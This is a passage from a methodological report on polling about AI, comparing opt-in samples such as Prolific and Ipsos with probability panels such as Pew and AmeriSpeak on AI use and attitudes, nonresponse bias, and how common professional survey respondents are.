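The Ipsos sample scored higher than the Prolific sample on all six indices, even though some measure sympathy for AI and others fear of it. A person who believes that AIs have minds may both care about them and fear them. But the Ipsos sample could also have scored higher because it contained more people who agree with whatever statement they are shown. More of the Ipsos sample believed that sentient AI already exists (17%, against 11% on Prolific), which fits either explanation.

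In guidance for researchers facing sceptical reviewers, Prolific argues that services which pool respondents from several outside panels have less control over who takes part. It cites a 2022 comparison by Peer and colleagues in which only Prolific delivered high data quality on every measure. If this also applies to the Ipsos sample, which came from several panels, careless answers in that sample could explain some of the AIMS gap. But attentive respondents aren't necessarily typical, and Prolific's argument doesn't show that its members think like the public.

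Surveys of random samples offer a partial check because they measured the public's contact with AI at about that time. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,123 members of its panel in February and March 2025, and 34% had ever used ChatGPT. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) found that 51% of AmeriSpeak respondents in April 2025 never used AI for personal activities. In AIMS, 48% of the Ipsos sample reported none of the listed experiences with AI, against 16% on Prolific. The questions differ, but the Ipsos sample's contact with AI looks similar to the public's, while the Prolific sample's looks higher. There is no equivalent check for moral concern or for the ban.

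### Facebook users and a random sample in Germany

*Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from the German social science research institute GESIS, compares answers about AI from two groups in a panel that combines survey answers with records of members' web browsing. GESIS recruited 1,768 members through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and another 800 from people who had taken part in ALLBUS, a long-running German survey with a random sample. The answers date from late 2023, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

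The Meta group used ChatGPT more. The share who said they used it regularly was twice as high as in the ALLBUS group. GESIS summarises such differences with a measure called the average absolute relative bias. For each possible answer, it takes the difference between the two groups' percentages, ignores whether it is positive or negative, and divides it by the ALLBUS percentage. The measure is the average of these results. If 10% of the Meta group and 5% of the ALLBUS group used ChatGPT regularly (invented figures with the real ratio), the line for that answer would be:

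(10 − 5) ÷ 5 = 1, or 100%

The samples differed by an average of 37% across the five answers, which ranged from using ChatGPT regularly to not knowing what it is. They differed most on regular use, by about 100%, so the other four differences must have averaged only about 21%.

For four statements about AI, such as that it makes life better or makes mistakes, the average relative difference was 15%. GESIS describes this as much smaller than the difference for use, but the two numbers are hard to compare because dividing by the ALLBUS percentage makes gaps on rare answers look large. A five-point gap is a relative difference of 100% when the benchmark is 5%, but 10% when the benchmark is 50%. On a statement that half of people agree with, a relative difference of 15% is seven or eight points, close to the AIMS gap on banning sentient AI.

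The measure also does not show the direction of the gap. GESIS had thought that social media users might be keener on new technology, or better informed and so more sceptical, and an average gap of 15% is compatible with either. The comparison is firm evidence that recruits from social media used AI more, but it shows only that their attitudes were somewhat different. The real gap in AI use may have been wider, since the ALLBUS members had also agreed to join a panel about digital behaviour.

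### Prolific users and Pew's question

For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya, Ovadya and colleagues asked members of the US public what a good chatbot response to someone with a mental health question should achieve, so that experts could turn the answers into rules for AI models. About 600 people took part for each of three topics, all recruited from Prolific in proportions that matched US adults on gender, age and political party.

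The study also recorded participants' opinion of AI, using the categories of Pew's question on excitement and concern, and compared the answers with Pew's 2023 results.

| Answer | Prolific participants | Pew, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 29% | 10% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 51% | 36% |
| More concerned than excited | 19% | 52% |

Concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by five to one in Pew's poll, while excited respondents outnumbered concerned ones by three to two in the Prolific sample. Timing can't explain the reversal, because Pew's figures had hardly changed by 2025.

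The two samples differed mostly in excitement about AI, since most people in both felt some concern. If people who answered "equally" count as both concerned and excited, 80% of the Prolific participants felt some excitement, compared with 46% of Pew's respondents, and 70% felt some concern, compared with 88%.

This was a check on a sample's make-up, not a designed experiment, so other things varied too. The Prolific participants were taking part in an online dialogue about chatbots, while Pew's panel members were answering a general survey. Still, the categories were the same, and the 33-point gap in concern is larger than nearly any difference that wording alone produced in the polls of 2026. It is also the clearest sign that a sample with quotas on age, gender and party can still hold views on AI far from the general public's.

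### AI use by sample type

Heavy use of AI is the most likely reason for results like these. People who join survey websites spend time online and are comfortable with new software, and many use AI more than the general public does. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, write that opt-in samples usually tilt towards people who are more engaged, more opinionated and more digitally connected. They work for NORC, which sells a competing product, but researchers who rely on Prolific share this concern. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, warns that Prolific users may be more technologically engaged and so more likely to use AI.

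AmeriSpeak provides a baseline. In April 2025, 14% of its respondents used AI daily in their personal lives and 51% never did. By November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 21% used it daily and 38% never used it.

People who take part in online studies can use AI much more than the general public. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 2,000 participants, of whom 36.5% used an AI assistant every day and only 4.5% never did. Some of the difference from AmeriSpeak will come from timing, since AI use was rising, and some from education, since 61% of the participants had a degree. But education doesn't explain all of it, because 22% of AmeriSpeak's graduates never used AI personally in November 2025, about five times the share in the experiment. Gender doesn't explain it either, since most of the participants were women, who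 use AI less than men do.

Opt-in panels also differ from each other. EMI, a company that supplies survey respondents, asked members of several consumer panels the same questions. It reports that 41% overall had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days, but 55% on one panel and 26% on another (EMI, 2026). EMI sells blends of panels, so it benefits from showing that they differ, but a 29-point gap would be hard to produce through presentation alone. An opt-in poll could therefore include too many AI users or too few, depending on the supplier.

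| Respondents | Kind of sample | Date | AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos and partner panels | Opt-in quota sample | November–December 2024 | 29% had had a conversation with a robot or AI | *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* |
| Prolific | Opt-in quota sample | November–December 2024 | 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI | *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* |
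| American Trends Panel | Probability-based panel | February–March 2025 | 34% had ever used ChatGPT | Pew Research Center |
| AmeriSpeak | Probability-based panel | April 2025 | 14% daily, 51% never (personal use) | NORC |
| AmeriSpeak | Probability-based panel | November 2025 | 21% daily, 38% never (personal use) | NORC |
| Several consumer panels | Opt-in samples | Published March 2026 | 41% had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days (26% to 55% by panel) | EMI |
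| Participants in an experiment | Study volunteers | Published 2026 | 36.5% daily, 4.5% never | *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* |

These figures need careful handling because people's reports of their own AI use depend heavily on the question. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) found that 60% of adults in July 2025 said they had ever used AI to search for information. In April, only 49% of respondents from the same panel had reported any personal use of AI. Perhaps some people don't think of searching as using AI until they see it listed.

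Survey dates matter just as much. PPC Land (2026) reports that Edison Research, surveying another randomly recruited panel, found that the share of adults who had used an AI platform in the past week rose from 52% in February 2026 to 65% in May. An accurate opt-in survey from May would therefore look biased next to a random one from February.

Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a monthly tracker that began in October 2026 with 2,015 adults from Ipsos's KnowledgePanel. Respondents first read that "AI service" means products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, then report their use over the past seven days. A researcher could ask an opt-in sample the same questions in the same month and use the tracker as a benchmark to see how far the sample is off.

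### How heavy AI use would shift a poll

AI users are much more optimistic about AI than non-users. In November 2025 NORC asked AmeriSpeak respondents whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years. Among daily users, 66% said better, compared with 50% of weekly users, 30% of occasional users and 19% of people who had never used it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a large survey of American adults, also lists past use of a model such as ChatGPT among the main traits associated with people's level of concern about AI, along with gender, trust in science and a preference for caution over unrestricted innovation.

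NORC's data can be used to estimate how much a surplus of AI users shifts a survey's results. Weighting each user group's answers by its share of NORC's sample gives 37% expecting AI to make society better, which matches the figure NORC reports for all adults. Weighting the same answers by the mix of users in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* raises that to about 52%, and lowers the share expecting AI to make society worse from 54% to about 44%. Changing only the mix of users therefore turns a sample that leans pessimistic into one that leans optimistic.

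The calculation assumes that daily users in an opt-in sample have similar views to daily users on AmeriSpeak, which may be wrong. It doesn't depend on whether using AI makes people more optimistic or optimistic people are more likely to try it, because a sample with too many users will be too optimistic in both cases.

The estimated shift of 15 points is in the same range as the 19-point gap in excitement between Prolific and Pew. It is harder to reconcile with the AIMS decomposition, in which contact with AI explained little. This may be partly because the outcomes differ. Expecting society to improve is a judgement about benefits, while the AIMS indices are about threat, moral concern and the prospect of sentient machines. Finding a chatbot useful every day gives a person an obvious reason to expect benefits, but not to think that advanced AI is safe.

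### Choosing to answer a survey about AI

Some self-selection happens after people have joined a panel. Prolific members can choose among studies, so a title can attract people who like the subject. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) partly attributes its participants' unusual familiarity with generative AI to the study title in its recruitment notice, "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes". It suggests leaving any mention of AI out of future notices. YouGov's members cannot pick their own surveys, so they have less opportunity to select themselves by topic.

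*Hybrid Panels* (2026) measured this kind of selection by asking respondents how likely they would be to join a survey panel that combines people with AI, and by giving them a standard scale of attitudes to AI. Those likely to join were more positive about AI, averaging 3.63 on the scale compared with 3.13 for those unlikely to join. They were also more often men and leaned further to the right, but were no better or worse educated than the rest. A panel that advertises its use of AI could therefore over-represent AI enthusiasts even if its members' education levels match the census.

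### Risk, regulation and use

The evidence of a difference is strongest for AI use. Prolific members and recruits from Meta's sites both had far more contact with AI than their comparison groups, in two countries and a year apart. EMI's panels varied, so the same may not be true of every supplier.

Prolific respondents seem consistently to see AI as less of a threat and to be less concerned about it than the general public, but this does not hold for opt-in samples in general. YouGov's volunteers in May 2026 were more likely than Pew's or AP-NORC's panel members to say that AI was moving too fast, though "not sure" answers may account for much of this difference. There was little sign of a gap in views on AI's effects on society. In YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), 36% of adult citizens in April 2025 expected the effects to be positive, and in August 37% of AmeriSpeak respondents expected AI to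 make society better. The wording differed, so the similarity could be luck. Even so, YouGov's selection and weighting may remove some of the tilt seen on Prolific. EMI found that the balance between excitement and nervousness about AI varied substantially between consumer panels.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (November 2026) found that 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 17% in Pew's 2025 report. This is probably weak evidence that opt-in respondents hold different views. AI practitioners in the same study were also far less favourable than Pew's experts (33% against 56%), and a gap in both groups is more likely to come from the questions, the date or a real change in mood.

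There is hardly any direct evidence on whether opt-in respondents hold different views on regulation. The AIMS result of 57% against 66% compares two opt-in samples, and it concerns a ban on sentient AI, an unusual policy that is more remote from most people's lives than safety testing or a new federal agency. Many of the headline findings on regulation would still hold with a nine-point error. For example, Navigator's 66% in favour of more regulation would fall to 57%, which is still a majority.

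Errors of this size matter more for trends. In the Sentience Institute's surveys on Ipsos and partner panels, support for the ban rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. If the institute had switched to Prolific for the 2024 survey, it would have reported a fall to 57%.

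## Are probability panels a reliable yardstick for public opinion on AI?

Prolific users are far more excited about AI than Pew's respondents. Concluding from this gap that the Prolific sample is wrong assumes that Pew's panel is close to the truth. On matters the government also measures, such as employment and smoking, probability-based panels are about twice as accurate as opt-in samples. But only about 3% of the people Pew tries to recruit answer a given AI survey, and there is no outside measure of opinion on AI to check their answers against.

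### Pew's test against government figures

In June and July 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 US adults each, 29,937 interviews in all. Three samples came from probability-based panels, including Pew's own, that recruit by post from random addresses. The other three were opt-in samples with identical quotas for age by sex, race and ethnicity, and education. Pew weighted all six the way it weights its own panel. It published the results in 2023 without naming the suppliers.

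Pew then compared the results with benchmarks, which are trusted figures from large government surveys and official records. The 28 variables covered voting, health, work, family and living situations. For each variable, Pew averaged the differences between the survey's percentages and the benchmark's, treating overestimates and underestimates the same. In an invented example, the government finds that 10% of adults smoke every day, 5% smoke some days, 20% have quit and 65% have never smoked, while a survey finds 14%, 6%, 21% and 59%. The errors are 4, 1, 1 and 6 points, which average 3 points. A sample's overall score is the mean of these averages across all 28 variables.

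| Sample | Where the respondents came from | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability-based panel 1 | Random postal addresses | 2.3 |
| Probability-based panel 2 | Random postal addresses | 3.0 |
| Probability-based panel 3 | Random postal addresses | 2.5 |
| Opt-in sample 1 | A marketplace that pools many suppliers | 6.4 |
| Opt-in sample 2 | One volunteer panel | 6.1 |
| Opt-in sample 3 | About three-fifths from one volunteer panel, the rest from three marketplaces | 5.0 |

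The probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. On some questions the opt-in samples were much further off, on average overstating the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and understating the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. According to Pew Research Center, 51% of the opt-in results missed their benchmark by more than five points, compared with 11% of the probability-based panels' results.

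The gap was widest for young and Hispanic adults. On the 25 variables with benchmarks for smaller groups, the opt-in samples missed by an average of 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 points for Hispanic adults, while the probability-based panels missed by 3.6 points for each. For people aged 65 and over, the opt-in error was 2.6 points. Pew Research Center thinks much of the difference comes from bogus respondents, who often claim to be young or Hispanic. Whatever the cause, an opt-in poll's figure for young adults' views of AI deserves more doubt than its figure for all adults.

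The probability-based panels did badly on one benchmark, turnout in the 2020 presidential election. All three overstated it by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point and the third was 3 points too high. People who accept a pollster's written invitation to join a panel seem to be unusually engaged citizens. Pew has since started weighting its panel to match turnout and vote choice in the 2024 election, using a national voter registry to check members' claims that they voted. The weighted panel has the right share of voters, but turnout can no longer serve as an independent test of how unusual its members are.

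### Academic reviews

Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in the most cited review, *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence*. They note that election polls with probability samples have usually predicted results better than polls with opt-in samples. They also give three conditions under which any sample can be accurate. People in the sample must resemble people outside it who share their measured traits, no part of the population can be missing entirely, and the mix of people must match the population or be adjustable to match it. On an AI question, the first condition means that a 40-year-old female graduate on the panel must see AI much as other 40-year-old female graduates do.

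Both kinds of sample need these conditions to hold. Probability theory gives a reason to expect this of a random draw, but with an opt-in sample the pollster has to assume that the quotas and weights cover every trait that matters for the topic. That assumption may fail for AI even if it works for voting.

A more recent review, *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026), shows that random recruitment doesn't guarantee accuracy. It combined 44 studies from 12 countries that compared probability-based online panels with benchmarks. The average relative error was 23%, or 2.3 points on a benchmark of 10%. The review covers only probability-based panels, so it doesn't contradict Pew's finding that opt-in samples do worse.

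Relative error was about 19 percentage points higher for highly sensitive questions than for questions that were not sensitive at all. It was about 15 points lower for ordered answers, such as "very", "somewhat" and "not at all", than for unordered categories. This is mildly encouraging for AI polls, because most questions about attitudes to AI have ordered answers and are not very sensitive. Still, the two features together left a lot of the variation in error unexplained.

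### How 91% and 3% can both be response rates

In August 2024, Pew invited 5,961 panel members to take a survey on AI and 5,410 of them did, a response rate of 91%. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, which is based on everyone Pew originally tried to recruit.

The table follows 1,000 such people through each stage, using the rates for that survey and for the June 2026 survey in Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026).

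| Stage | Rate, August 2024 | People left | Rate, June 2026 | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the recruitment survey | 11% | 110 | 12% | 120 |
| Agreed to join the panel | 73% | 80 | 74% | 89 |
| Still active when the AI survey began | 40% | 32 | 40% | 36 |
| Answered the AI survey | 91% | 29 | 86% | 31 |

Most of the loss happens at the first stage, before anyone has heard about a survey on AI. The panel also loses many people at the third stage, but not all of them chose to leave, because Pew retires members from overrepresented groups.

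The 91% completion rate offers some reassurance. People who dislike the subject of AI can skip a survey about it, but in August 2024 only 9% of the invited members failed to complete the survey. Even if their views differed by 20 points from those of the members who answered, the result would have moved by less than two points. Any serious bias would have to come from who joins the panel and who stays, or from the effect of answering repeated surveys.

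### When nonresponse biases an AI question

The size of the error depends on two things:

error = share of people who did not answer × (result among those who answered − result among those who did not)

Suppose 60% of a poll's respondents want safety tests for AI systems and the cumulative response rate is 3%. If 60% of the other 97% also want tests, nonresponse causes no error. If only 50% of them do, it causes an error of 0.97 × 10, or 9.7 percentage points.

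A higher response rate would help less than one might expect. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, put the response rate of telephone surveys in the 1990s at 36%. With the same ten-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents, the error at that rate would be 6.4 points. They also cite the 2020 American National Election Study, a large academic survey in which Trump supporters were less likely to take part despite a response rate of 36.7%.

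Nonresponse biases answers to a question about AI when the traits that make people answer surveys are also related to their views of AI. In NORC's figures from November 2025, 21% of adults used AI daily. Of these, 66% expected it to make society better, compared with about 29% of other adults, which gives 37% overall. As a rough illustration, suppose those figures are true but daily users are twice as likely as other people to join a panel and keep answering. The poll would then show 42%.

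The survey would show 42% whether the two groups' response rates were 60% and 30% or 2% and 1%, because only the ratio between the rates matters. Low response rates are dangerous because they allow large ratios. If 60% of one group answers, no other group can be twice as likely to answer, but if 1% answers, another group could be ten times as likely.

*Hybrid Panels* (August 2026) reports a link between willingness to join a panel and attitudes to AI. Among its 1,201 Prolific members in Germany, the 69% who would probably join a panel that combines people with AI averaged 3.63 on attitudes to AI, against 3.13 for the rest. The whole sample averaged about 3.48, so a panel made up only of willing people would come out about 0.15 too high.

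The result is limited evidence about Pew's panel. The researchers told people that AI might help them answer, add information or answer in their place, which gave anyone who distrusts AI an obvious reason to refuse. A general survey panel doesn't give them that reason, and 83% of the same sample said they would probably join an ordinary panel. The researchers compared AI attitudes only for the hybrid version, but the same comparison for the ordinary panel would have been more useful here. They also measured only stated intentions, among people who had already signed up to a survey site.

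For Pew, the more plausible danger is an indirect link between declining to join the panel and views on AI. Someone who ignores a pollster's letter may also distrust large institutions, including AI companies, or be uncomfortable filling in forms online. Pew's weighting accounts for some of this because it includes internet use, volunteering, religion and party as well as demographics, but it doesn't include AI use. The weighted panel can therefore have the right share of people who are online all day and still have too many chatbot users among them.

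Weighting can also increase a survey's error. Enns and Marshall describe a survey in which less educated people seldom take part and those who do are unusually interested in politics. Weighting by education gives these respondents more influence, so the estimate of political interest becomes less accurate. The same could happen in surveys about AI if the few less educated people on a panel were unusually comfortable with new technology.

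### The case against calling opt-in samples representative

*AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (2010), written by a task force of the pollsters' professional association, advised researchers to avoid claims of "representativeness" for volunteer panels. Langer built a 2026 conference talk around that advice. He argued that a volunteer panel might match the public on one question and miss badly on the next, and that pollsters have no theory to predict which will happen. Bilgen and Dutwin make the same point when they call opt-in surveys a gamble with unknown odds.

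Pollsters cannot easily check how a commercial panel recruits and screens its members. Langer asked suppliers for evidence of how their recruitment and quality checks worked in practice, and had not received it by the time he gave his talk. Jerit and Barabas (2023) are more sympathetic to opt-in samples, praising their low cost and accessibility, but they also see the secrecy of commercial suppliers as the main obstacle to using them well. Langer also lists eight studies in which statistical adjustment did not consistently make opt-in results more accurate.

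Some news organisations have made this position a rule. ABC News does not consider fully opt-in polls valid and reliable enough to meet its standards, though it may report polls that properly combine randomly selected and volunteer respondents.

### The case for opt-in samples

The simplest arguments for using volunteers are cost and speed. Volunteers are cheap enough that a researcher can interview hundreds of people from a small group, such as translators whose work AI is changing, when a randomly recruited panel might contain only a few. AAPOR's task force accepted part of this argument. Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels* reports that it agreed volunteers can be an appropriate choice when a study does not need precise population figures. A good example is an experiment that randomly gives people different versions of a question about AI, because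 it measures the difference between two groups drawn from the same pool of volunteers.

Elections pose the harder challenge to probability panels because polls can be checked against the result. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a company that sells both probability and opt-in samples. Just over two weeks before the 2020 election, Enns ran an expensive probability-based survey that showed Joe Biden winning by 20.8 points, overstating his margin by more than 16 points. Enns and a colleague also examined 355 polls of likely voters from the last two months of that campaign. The 81 probability-based polls had a larger average error than the opt-in polls, and all of them overstated Biden's vote share.

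Probability-based and opt-in polls were about equally accurate in the 2024 election. Probability-based polls were 0.9 points more accurate overall, but opt-in polls were 1 point more accurate among pollsters that had joined an AAPOR transparency scheme or archived their data. Pew Research Center also acknowledges that the usual advantage of random samples has not held in recent election polls.

Defenders of opt-in panels also argue that good modelling can replace the random draw. In 2016, Pew ran ten parallel surveys, nine with opt-in panels and one with its own panel, and YouGov's opt-in panel consistently beat the rest, including Pew's. Doug Rivers, writing for YouGov soon afterwards, said that refusals and dropouts had "destroyed any claim to being a true probability sample" for panels like Pew's. He had co-founded the company that built what is now Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, which is also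 a probability panel.

Rivers recommended YouGov's method of matching on political as well as demographic traits. He argued that balancing a few demographic traits doesn't remove selection bias from either kind of sample. Pew has moved towards this view since the 2016 study. It now adjusts for volunteering and religion, and invites a selected part of its panel instead of everyone. YouGov also credits its election forecasts to models that estimate opinion for many narrow groups of people and weight the results by each group's share of the population.

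### How far each side is right

Enns and Marshall object mainly that Pew's 2023 study tested mediocre opt-in samples. Two of the three relied on marketplaces, and all three used simple quotas. Pew therefore didn't test anything like YouGov's matching, so its result shouldn't count against every opt-in poll. They make a similar complaint about Cornesse and colleagues' review, which used data collected between 1999 and 2012. Since then, response rates for random samples have fallen sharply and opt-in methods have changed.

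Both objections are fair, but many AI surveys, such as the Sentience Institute's, use the same kind of sample Pew tested, and Pew's study is the best available guide to their accuracy. The accuracy of YouGov's AI polls is a more open question.

The election record is also weaker evidence of a panel's accuracy on AI opinion than it looks. A good forecast depends mostly on getting the balance between the parties right, and opinions on AI cut across parties, so a company could forecast elections correctly and still have too many AI enthusiasts on its panel. The Prolific sample that Konya and colleagues recruited had the right mix of parties but leaned towards excitement about AI, the reverse of Pew's result.

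The same reasoning is a partial defense of the probability-based panels. Their failures in 2020 show that Trump voters were less willing to answer polls, not that the people who answered had unusual views on AI. But those failures are hard to square with Bilgen and Dutwin's claim that the errors of probability samples are "measurable, bounded, and understood". All 81 polls missed in the same direction, which chance alone doesn't explain, and the margin of error covers only chance.

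Dutwin (2025), also from NORC, takes a less absolute view, conceding that opt-in estimates often come close to national benchmarks but are less stable for particular groups. Pew's results for young and Hispanic adults fit this pattern.

### No benchmark exists for opinions on AI

Pew could test its panel's accuracy on food stamps because the government keeps good figures on who receives them. The government has no such figures on how many Americans want AI development to slow down, and any attempt to produce them would be another survey that some people would refuse to answer. Researchers therefore have to infer the accuracy of AI polls from accuracy on other topics.

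Probability-based panels have been accurate on marital status, home ownership and smoking, so their members probably resemble the public in many ordinary respects. But in the comparison of Prolific and Ipsos respondents, age, income, politics and other measured traits explained very little of the gap in AI attitudes, so a panel that matches the public on such traits can still misrepresent its views on AI. The better argument for random recruitment is based on how people join. Pew's members joined because a letter came to their address, whereas Prolific's members had already gone looking for paid work online.

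Agreement between probability-based panels doesn't show that they are accurate either. All three panels in Pew's study overstated turnout by nearly the same amount, because they recruited in similar ways and missed similar people. If people who never answer surveys are more hostile to AI than those who do, Pew and AP-NORC would both understate hostility to AI and still agree with each other.

NORC is well placed to test whether people who never join its AmeriSpeak panel have different views on AI. It could compare people who joined at the first request with those who joined only after an interviewer came to the door. If the two groups had similar views, people who never joined would be more likely to share them. If the reluctant group were much more worried about AI, or much less interested in it, the headline figures would probably understate worry or overstate interest.

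Until someone runs such a test, the worst error on Pew's benchmarks is a rough guide to how far to trust probability-based panels. If a panel were off by 9 points on AI, as it was on turnout, that error would be far too small to explain the 33-point gap in concern between Pew's respondents and Konya's Prolific users. But it could explain the gap of seven or eight points between YouGov and the two probability-based panels on whether AI is moving too fast, and on that question YouGov's volunteers could be closer to the truth.

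## How common are professional respondents, and do they answer differently?

People can't volunteer for Pew's panel, but they can join a dozen opt-in panels and treat answering surveys as a job. Survey researchers have argued for about twenty years over how many of these professional respondents there are and whether they make the data less accurate. This matters particularly for polls about AI, because people who work online all day may see AI differently from the public.

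### Why asking people undercounts

Researchers have never agreed on how many surveys make someone a professional respondent. Hillygus, Jackson and Young (2014), in *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels*, found that some studies set the threshold at four surveys a month and others at thirty, while others counted the panels a person had joined.

Until recently, nearly every estimate relied on respondents' own reports. Hillygus and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults through YouGov during the 2010 congressional elections. Respondents reported taking an average of 4.5 surveys in the past four weeks, and 36.5% said they belonged to three or more panels.

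Figures like these are probably too low. Respondents may underreport how many surveys they take because some panel companies discourage frequent survey-taking, because they think researchers disapprove of it, or because they don't remember. Hillygus and colleagues suspected that people who reported taking no other surveys were the most likely to be lying, so they repeated the analysis without them. The differences between frequent and infrequent survey-takers became clearer in almost every case, as one would expect if some of the people they excluded were professionals.

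A few professionals can supply a large share of a poll's answers. Suppose a panel has 1,000 members, of whom 10 take 100 surveys a month and the rest take one each. Those ten are 1% of the members but complete 1,000 of the month's 1,990 surveys, or about half. Real panels can be nearly as lopsided. Hillygus and colleagues cite a 2006 study by comScore, an internet measurement company, in which fewer than 1% of the members of America's ten largest market research panels completed 34% of the questionnaires.

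### Counting visits to survey sites

*Survey Professionalism* (Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) uses browsing records rather than self-reports to measure what people did online. The records came from three groups of US respondents who had agreed to share them: 707 people recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2018, 957 YouGov members in 2018, and 2,222 people from the marketplace Lucid in 2019. The Facebook and Lucid respondents uploaded up to 90 days of desktop browser history. The YouGov members supplied about two months of data through tracking software that also covered their phones.

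To identify survey sites, the researchers started with a published list of questionnaire software, such as Qualtrics and SurveyMonkey. They added every site with "survey" in its host name, the part of a web address before the first single slash. Two assistants then went through the 500 most visited sites in each sample by hand. The researchers also counted the steps around a survey as visits, such as choosing one from a list or collecting the reward, so there are many more visits than surveys.

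They then tried four definitions of a professional:

- someone who averages more than 100 survey visits per day online
- someone who makes more than half of all their visits to survey sites
- someone who spends more than half of their browsing time on survey sites
- someone who meets any of these three conditions

| Sample | Survey sites' share of all visits | Survey sites' share of browsing time | Professionals, lowest estimate | Professionals, meeting any condition |
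|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisements, 2018 | 10.2% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 11.9% |
| YouGov, 2018 | 23.9% | 18.2% | 7.6% | 16.6% |
| Lucid, 2019 | 54.6% | 43.0% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

Lucid respondents visited survey sites about nine times as often as they visited Google. Estimates of how common professional respondents are vary a great deal with the definition used, but the samples rank in the same order under every definition, and Lucid's lowest estimate is twice YouGov's highest.

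These figures could be too high because people who take surveys for money are probably also more willing to sell their browsing history. Only 16% of the people who started the Lucid survey agreed to share theirs, for up to $25. YouGov also pays its members to share their browsing history. According to *Exposed* (2025), a study of online privacy, they earn 2,000 points for joining the tracking scheme and another 1,000 for a full month of activity.

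Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues weighted the people who shared their data to match all participants on traits such as age and education, but this weighting can't correct for differences in how much people want the money. They therefore recalculated their lowest estimates, assuming that professionals were rarer among those who refused to share. This reduced the estimated proportion of professionals to 1.1% for Facebook, just under 5% for YouGov and about 20% for Lucid.

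Given the refusal rates, these lower figures imply that refusers were about half as likely as sharers to be professionals. In the worst case, where none of the refusers were professionals, the Lucid share would be only about 5%. A check on the YouGov sample was more reassuring. People who are keen on the money should be less likely to drop out before the second round of a survey, but the sharers dropped out about as often as other members.

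The records could also miss professionals, because the Facebook and Lucid data covered only desktop browsers. A person who took many surveys, all on a phone, would have appeared to take none.

### Newer counts

The browsing records are seven or eight years old and predate ChatGPT. More recent counts rely on self-reports or on the devices people use.

In 2022, NORC asked 3,331 AmeriSpeak members and 5,855 opt-in respondents how many surveys they had completed in the past 30 days. Hansen, Bilgen and Dutwin (2023), in *Research on "Professional Respondents" in Nonprobability Panels*, report a median of 3 for AmeriSpeak members and 10 for opt-in respondents. AmeriSpeak invites its members to two or three surveys a month, which could account for nearly all the surveys they completed.

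Conjointly, a company that sells survey tools and respondents, surveyed 554 Americans on eleven panels in June 2026. Shen (2026), in *How do different research panels compare for participants in 2026?*, reports that 11% took 110 or more surveys a month, up from 8% in 2025, though the rise could be due to chance. The median was 90 a month on Prolific and 10 on a panel called Tap Research. Many studies of AI attitudes recruit on Prolific, which the browsing study didn't cover. These self-reports may be too high, since Shen notes that some people may count surveys that turned them away.

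Counting surveys by device avoids relying on respondents' memory. Pepin, Weber and colleagues, in *Separating myth from reality*, cite a 2021 study by CASE4Quality, a coalition of companies that buy market research, in which 3% of devices completed 19% of all surveys. They also quote a researcher at the survey company Potloc, who found in 2024 that more than 26,000 people entering one study had averaged 21.8 survey attempts a day.

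However, marketplaces route people from one survey to another, so someone with 22 attempts may have completed only a few. Pepin and colleagues are also campaigning for stricter quality standards. Even so, the newer counts give no sign that heavy survey-taking has become rarer since 2019.

### Do professionals answer differently?

Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues compared professionals with other respondents in each of their samples, mainly defining professionals as people with more than 100 survey visits a day. On Lucid, professionals were older, better educated and more likely to be white, but only the age difference held up under every definition. Professionals tended to be more conservative in all three samples, but this difference was robust only on Lucid. They were more interested in politics than other respondents on Lucid, but on YouGov they knew less about politics and followed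 it less.

The researchers conclude that there are no consistent differences in demographics or politics. That is a fair reading of the three samples, but two of them included too few professionals to detect any but large differences. By the lowest estimate, there were about 12 in the Facebook sample and 73 in the YouGov sample. The Lucid sample had several hundred, and it did show several differences.

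The clearest difference was in speed. The median professional finished the survey 7% faster than the median non-professional on Lucid, 13% faster on Facebook and 19% faster on YouGov. This could mean that professionals read less carefully, or just that they have had a lot of practice.

The researchers also looked for straight-lining, which means giving the same answer to every question in a grid. They used grids in which some statements expressed opposite views to others. In the Facebook survey, for example, a person who strongly agreed with all five statements about gun control would have contradicted themselves. Professionals straight-lined slightly more often in all three samples, but the difference was statistically significant only on YouGov, and only under the main definition.

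People who click at random should give different answers when they see the same question again. Each survey had more than one round, so the researchers could compare answers to about 240 repeated questions. On average, professionals' answers were as stable as everyone else's. Stability differed significantly between the two groups on roughly one question in six, but sometimes the professionals were more consistent. Stability is only a partial test of honesty, because people who agree with everything also give stable answers.

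Two experiments in the Lucid survey had the same effects on professionals as on other respondents. If that holds generally, professionals shouldn't do much harm to studies that randomly assign different versions of an AI question.

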